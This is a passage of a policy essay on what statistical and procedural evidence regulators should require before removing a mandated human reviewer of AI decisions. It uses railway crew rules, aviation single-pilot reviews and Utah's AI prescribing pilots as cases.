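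Some researchers would rather test oversight than give up on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods that regulators might use under the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but they need an experiment to find out whether anyone presses it in time. This position overlaps with Green's, since Green also wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it.

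Defenders of human review can also reply that people do more than catch errors. An official can hear about unusual circumstances missing from the data, and can be held responsible for the decision. This is a good argument for appeals, in which somebody brings new information, but it hardly supports having a reviewer who approves hundreds of scores a day and never speaks to the people concerned.

### Calls for more human control

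Political pressure for human control has grown at the same time. Less than ten months after Britain made it easier to take humans out of individual decisions, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that covers human oversight.

These policies can coexist because Burnham warned mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, while the 2025 act governs matters such as loans and job applications. But public concern extends beyond the most advanced systems. The ICO cites a survey in which 91 percent of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. Governments may find it easier to promise human control in general than to fund it in specific places, such as a benefits office.

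### Where the railway comparison fails

Railway crews usually have some time to react, and even the crew at Casselton had a moment to brace for the collision. An AI system that screens card payments can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one. A person overseeing such a system can set limits in advance, stop it or correct mistakes later, but can't approve each decision. Requiring individual approval would either stop the system from working or lead people to approve decisions without reviewing them.

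A high volume of decisions makes human review harder but safety much easier to measure. The FRA might need decades to detect even a large increase in accidents on one-person trains, while a bank or large employer can collect thousands of decisions in a few weeks. A lack of data is therefore a much weaker excuse for an AI company than for a railroad, at least for everyday errors. Rare disasters are difficult to count in either field.

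AI systems also change much more often than trains. A locomotive works much the same way from year to year, so its past record helps predict how it will perform. An AI software update that improves average performance can introduce new errors in particular cases, and the record that justified removing a human may then come from a version that nobody uses any more. Under special approval, a railroad needs new permission for any change that could affect safety. If regulators applied that to every software update, they would either delay useful fixes or start approving updates without looking at them. Europe's exemption for existing models ends only with a "significant change" to the design, which leaves room to dispute whether each update qualifies.

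Most people who check AI output don't have a union defending that task, which may be the biggest difference from the railway case. Train crews had contracts, lobbyists and lawyers, and their unions helped produce more than 13,000 comments on the FRA's proposal. Truck drivers also have unions, which supported the California bills that Newsom vetoed. But a recruiter or benefits officer usually reviews AI decisions as one part of a larger job, and might be glad to give up that part.

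This should make it easier to remove reviewers who contribute nothing, since fewer people's wages depend on keeping them. But fewer people will also describe what the reviewers did, as conductors did for the FRA, or warn the public when a company removes them. The people the system makes decisions about have the most reason to object, but they may never have known that anyone was checking.

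## What evidence should be needed before a required human is removed

Few people who check AI output have a union defending that task, so the rule that requires them has to state in advance what evidence would justify removing them.

### Who proves what, and how much

One answer is to remove the person unless somebody shows that doing so causes harm. This was largely the rule for railroad firemen after 1963, when railroads could cut most of their jobs first and the union had to prove afterwards that accidents had followed. The rule gets rid of useless jobs quickly. But where accidents are rare, or nobody counts them, harm won't show up for years, so the person is removed whether or not the job was needed.

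The opposite approach is to keep the person until somebody shows that operating without them is equally safe. The FRA applies this standard to large railroads through its "as safe or safer" test, and EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, took much the same approach to airline pilots. This protects the public while evidence is limited, but it also keeps some people who add nothing to safety.

Utah lets companies try out AI under temporary waivers of state rules. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that "the evidence we require rises with the risk". The office is less willing to test a tool if a wrong answer could do great harm, or harm that would be hard to undo.

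Scaling the required evidence to the potential harm is the most sensible of the three approaches, since removing a person from the choice of an acne cream shouldn't take as much evidence as removing one from an oil train. But the worst accidents are usually the rarest, so accident counts will provide the least evidence about the systems for which a regulator wants the strongest proof.

Under a European Union regulation (2013), a railway planning a change must decide whether the change is significant enough to need the full safety procedure. The railway considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether it can monitor the change, and whether it can go back to the old system. Utah's office also considers reversibility, but in the sense of whether a patient would recover.

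The evidence needed before a required human is removed should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily it could be reversed. If an AI prescribes the wrong acne cream, the rash will usually heal, and a doctor can take over the next day. Wrongly removing a railroad's conductors may kill people, and replacing the conductors takes time.

A 2015 amendment to the European regulation limited how often technical equipment may fail. A failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths may happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people, the limit is once in ten million hours. In *Is it safe enough*, van Veen (2017) questioned whether testing would reveal failures that rare. By the 3/*n* rule, equipment would need 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years, to show that it met even the looser limit.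 Engineers can test many copies at once, but they mostly have to rely on analysing the design and comparing it with equipment that already works.

### Choosing what to compare with

French railways developed a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The overall risk of a new transport system must be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system.

The word "globally" lets a new system be worse in one respect if it is better in others. That makes sense for a driverless metro, where platform doors might prevent more deaths than a driver would. Such a trade is harder to accept when it makes some people safer and others less safe, and the FRA's crew rule limits these trades in emergencies. The principle, like the FRA's test, is also easier to meet for a company with a poor record.

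Britain chose a more demanding comparison for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard excludes people who drive drunk, text or speed, who are all counted in the average. Suppose they drive 10 percent of the miles and cause 40 percent of the injury crashes (these figures are invented). Everyone else then causes 60 percent of the crashes over 90 percent of the miles, so their crash rate is a third below the average, and an automated car only as safe as the average driver would not meet the standard.

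Nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover, so the regulator has to estimate their crash rate. Manufacturers will argue for a high estimate because it is easier for their vehicles to beat.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, used a more realistic baseline. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. EASA asked whether this would be as safe as normal two-pilot flying, including the short naps that pilots may occasionally take at the controls now.

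Part of the evidence came from an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. EASA reports that researchers used it in September 2024 to study pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and when something failed. Simulators suit this question well because researchers can stage many emergencies without waiting for real ones. The weakness is that pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

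EASA concluded that equal safety between single-pilot and two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It could not resolve the problems of pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before reconsidering, the agency wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, with automatic backups.

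This is more useful than a plain refusal because it gives manufacturers some idea of what to build. It doesn't show that flying with one pilot in cruise is dangerous. The Canadian investigators of Lac-Mégantic also couldn't reach a conclusion about crew size, but they had no default to apply. In aviation the default is two pilots, so the second pilot is still required.

### Listing the tasks and measuring the baseline

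A removal standard should begin with a list of what the person does, which the FRA already asks of railroads that apply to run one-person trains. Utah's other main prescribing pilot shows how easily something can be left off such a list. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled refills of existing prescriptions, with doctors checking its decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lists what the AI must do: verify the medication, ask about new side effects, check for allergies and drug interactions, and assess whether the drug still works.

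The American College of Physicians (ACP) pointed out that a refill request can also be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctors may not think of this as a step in renewing a prescription, so a list based only on the official procedure could leave it out. Interviews like those with freight conductors can uncover some of these habits.

The next step is to measure how well the present arrangement works, including how often the person catches an error. Ordinary records rarely show this, but a company can plant known errors among real cases and count how many its reviewers stop, much as researchers have done with radiologists. If reviewers miss a planted error, someone has to remove it before it reaches a patient or customer. Reviewers who know about the tests may also be more careful than usual.

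A fair baseline describes what people do in practice. When Utah considered whether Doctronic's AI should need access to a patient's existing health record, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) looked at the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. If doctors often renew without the full record, requiring it for the AI would hold the AI to a higher standard than the doctors. A regulator might still want the higher standard if a machine can easily obtain the record.

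### How a non-inferiority test works

Once a regulator has a baseline, it needs a way to decide whether the new arrangement is close enough to it. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests for this, for instance when they compare a cheaper treatment with an established one.

The test starts by assuming that removing the person raises the error rate by at least the margin *d*, so that *p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ *d*, where *p*₀ is the error rate with the person and *p*₁ is the rate without. The company passes only if its data rule this out, which usually means that the upper 95 percent confidence bound on *p*₁ − *p*₀ is below *d*.

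This keeps the burden of proof on the company. If it collects too little data, the bound will be high and the company will fail. With an ordinary significance test, too little data would tend to help the company, because a small study often finds no difference even when one exists.

The margin largely determines how much data the company needs. Suppose again that two-person crews fail to secure a parked train properly 10 percent of the time, and that lone engineers are just as good. With a margin of 5 percentage points, inspectors would need to check about 450 trains of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of passing the lone engineers. With a margin of 2 points, they would need to check about 2,800 of each kind, and with a margin of 1 point, about 11,000.

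Taken literally, "as safe or safer" sets the margin at zero. Lone engineers who were exactly as good as two-person crews would then fail 95 percent of the time, however many trains inspectors checked. A regulator that wants equally safe operations to pass therefore needs to allow a margin, even a small one.

The margin must also be smaller than the person's whole contribution. Suppose an AI system makes errors in 5 percent of cases and a reviewer catches two-fifths of them. That leaves 3 percent, so the reviewer contributes 2 percentage points. With a margin of 3 points and enough data, the company could remove the reviewer, put nothing in their place and still pass. Drug regulators avoid this by setting the margin at a fraction of the old drug's proven benefit, often half, which here would be 1 point.

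Any margin above zero allows some extra harm. Over 100,000 decisions, a margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 1,000 more errors. A regulator should publish and defend the margin rather than leave officials to decide case by case how much extra risk to tolerate. The public should also get something in return for that risk. About three months into the refill pilot, Utah had only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

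Companies can run these tests on AI much more easily than railroads can on trains. Nolla Health's *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis* is a registered study with a non-inferiority comparison and a planned enrollment of 30 clinicians. It covers diagnosis and medical interviewing, and its clinicians can come from fields as different as dermatology and psychiatry, so it will probably show little about how well AI prescribes for any one condition.

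### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah began letting Nolla Health's AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments. If a patient is pregnant, is breastfeeding or has severe acne, it must refuse them or pass them to a doctor.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages in which the doctor's role shrinks. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors review a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

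Descriptions of the pilot vary. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one doctor in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. The state's description agrees with ABC's on both points.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, although in the later stages that doctor may not have seen it before it was sent.

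Removing the required human in stages limits how many people a bad system can harm before someone notices. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That description is accurate, and it matters if occasional checks would miss a serious problem.

### What 100 and 500 patients would show

If doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3 percent, or 1 in 33. If they find none among 500 patients, the upper limit falls to 0.6 percent, or 1 in 167. The table shows how often systems with different error rates would complete each stage with no serious errors found.

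| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13 percent | Under 0.01 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 37 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 percent | 95 percent |

A clean record with 500 people would be strong evidence that the system makes serious errors less often than 1 time in 100. It would hardly help to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. If the app later served 100,000 people, it would make about 100 serious errors at the first rate and 10 at the second.

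The result also depends on what the company counts. In the first stage, two doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so a lack of serious adverse events would show only that the AI and two doctors are safe together, which few people would have doubted. The number of serious mistakes the doctors had to stop would be more useful. The state's summary of the criteria comes closer to this by requiring that the AI miss no "hard stops", the cases it must refuse or pass on.

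Four weeks is also a short time to judge acne treatment, which commonly takes two or three months to work. A stage could end before anyone knows whether the first patients' skin has improved.

Even a perfect record wouldn't show that the AI is as good as a doctor, because doctors rarely make serious mistakes with mild acne either. If doctors make one serious mistake in every 1,000 prescriptions (an invented figure), it would take about 10,000 patients to reliably detect that the AI makes twice as many.

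The 95 percent agreement target is easier to measure but harder to interpret. If doctors agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 90 percent. The agreement rate also doesn't show who was right or whether a disagreement mattered. Five disagreements could mean that doctors preferred a different cream or that patients were at real risk. In the refill pilot, Doctronic graded its disagreements by risk and reported none worse than "minor-to-moderate", which is more informative than a percentage.

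Doctors who see the AI's recommendation first will probably agree with it more often than if they decided on their own. This also makes it hard to interpret Nolla's report that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its earlier recommendations. Utah could address the problem with little extra work, because two doctors already review each of the first 100 cases. One of them could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The state would also learn how often two doctors agree with each other. If they agree only 90 percent of the time, it makes little sense to require 95 percent agreement from the AI.

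The monthly sample in the last stage is too small to reliably catch mistakes that nobody complains about. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains a serious mistake that goes unnoticed. A 10 percent sample would include that prescription about one month in ten. The pilot lasts a year, so the final stage can run for about nine months at most. Over nine months, the sample would have about a 61 percent chance of catching at least one of these mistakes.

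This is probably enough for mild acne, because most mistakes would cause irritation or delay, and patients can message a doctor at any time. An equally clean record over the AI's first 500 cases would not be enough for a drug that can kill a patient at the wrong dose.

### Who checks the results

A company that wants to remove a reviewer shouldn't be the only judge of whether the test went well. In the refill pilot, the company's own doctors reported the early figures from a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Outsiders can also look for different problems, as when a third party deliberately tried to misuse Doctronic's system and found possible weaknesses that agreement rates among ordinary patients would not have revealed.

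Reviewers need to be involved early. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter on 20 April that it had learned of the refill agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The state refused the next day because doctors were still approving every refill. That was a fair reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't answer the board's concern about later phases. The board has since set up a working group that gives its views on new proposals.

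The federal government might be another check, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review.

An assessor's independence is hard to guarantee. The European railway regulation requires an outside or separate assessment body to check how a railway has handled the risks of a significant change, but the railway usually appoints that body itself. Accreditation helps, though an assessor who wants more work has a reason not to be too critical. It would be better for the regulator to choose the assessor and the railway to pay.

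### Restoring the human

In the acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI must then stop prescribing on its own, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription.

Such a trigger will sometimes restore the doctors even when severe events are no more common with the AI. Suppose a severe event follows 1 prescription in 1,000 no matter who writes it, and the app issues 1,000 a month. There would then be a 63 percent chance of at least one event in any month. Frequent pauses may be tolerable in a pilot. A permanent rule would work better if it paused the system briefly after each event and restored full review for longer only if the rate of events was clearly higher than with doctors.

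Restoring the human also requires people who can still do the job. If an app issued 10,000 prescriptions a month and each review took three minutes, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time doctors. A company that no longer employed those doctors would have to suspend the service or let the AI prescribe without review. The rule should therefore name who would step in and how quickly, and require the service to stop if they can't. Railroads would have to keep enough certified conductors to cover the one-person trains, which would use up some of the savings from smaller crews.

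As a further safeguard, Utah's waivers expire. Each lasts up to 12 months, and the office can grant at most two extensions of the same length. If nobody has changed the underlying rule by then, it applies again in full and the required person returns, unlike under attrition on the railways, where doing nothing eventually removes the person.

### When the software changes

A clean record is evidence only about the version of the system that produced it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep" in the refill pilot. Once a state has accepted an AI tool, the company may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny.

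The acne pilot has some protection against this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment to the company's proposal, which contains its safety plan. Whether a software update counts as an amendment depends on how closely the proposal describes the software.

Restarting the trial after every update isn't practical. Instead, an independent assessor could keep a collection of old cases, including many rare and difficult ones, and run each new version on them. The assessor would have to keep the cases secret so that the company couldn't tune its system to them. Minor updates that did well could go ahead, but a new underlying model, or a version that did worse, would go back to full human review. The collection still couldn't cover failures that nobody has thought of.

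Each new version should also be compared with the original human-staffed system. If a company only has to show that each version is no more than 1 percentage point worse than the last, five updates could make the system 5 points worse without failing a test. Drug researchers call this problem "biocreep". A railroad that cuts its crew one job at a time, and compares each crew only with the previous one, could have the same problem.

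### Useless jobs and easy cases

A standard this demanding could preserve jobs that serve no purpose, as some railway managers said of the fireman's job on a diesel. But if a reviewer catches nothing, the company can show it quickly. By the 3/*n* rule, a reviewer who misses all of 60 planted errors almost certainly catches fewer than 5 percent of errors like them. Removing that reviewer can increase errors only slightly, so the company should be able to pass a non-inferiority test.

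A reviewer may catch nothing because they have too little time. A recruiter with 30 seconds for each applicant will miss most planted errors, and a company could cause this by overloading its reviewers. Regulators should therefore also test reviewers under reasonable conditions. If they do well with more time, the better remedy may be to give them that time. If they still catch nothing, the company should be free to assign them to other work.

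The opposite objection is that companies could pass a lax standard by counting only easy cases. In the first five months of the refill pilot, the AI recommended a renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals and wanted more information in the rest. The 91 percent covers only cases the AI did not refer, and it would probably have been higher if the AI had referred more of the doubtful ones. Doctors already thought that 31 percent of the referred cases did not need a doctor.

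A cautious system should pass difficult cases to a doctor, and Utah tells companies to treat this as a success. But the state should always publish the share of cases passed on next to the agreement rate, and let the AI work alone only on the kinds of cases it has not passed on.

The refill pilot's target is stricter than the one for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement over 250 cases, then more than 99 percent over the next 1,000. Whether 91 percent falls short depends on whether a doctor's request for more information counts as disagreement with the AI. If a company and a regulator haven't settled that before the trial, they could argue about it for months.

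Utah has already fixed a rule that could have let an AI qualify mostly on easy cases. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 refills in total. If nearly all of them had been for common blood pressure pills, the AI could then have renewed other kinds of drugs even though doctors had checked few of its renewals for them. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 refills. Less common drugs will take longer to qualify, so the patients who take them will wait longer for any benefit from the AI.

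The same approach would suit railroads. A trial of one-person crews on a flat line beside a highway should justify permitting them only on similar lines.
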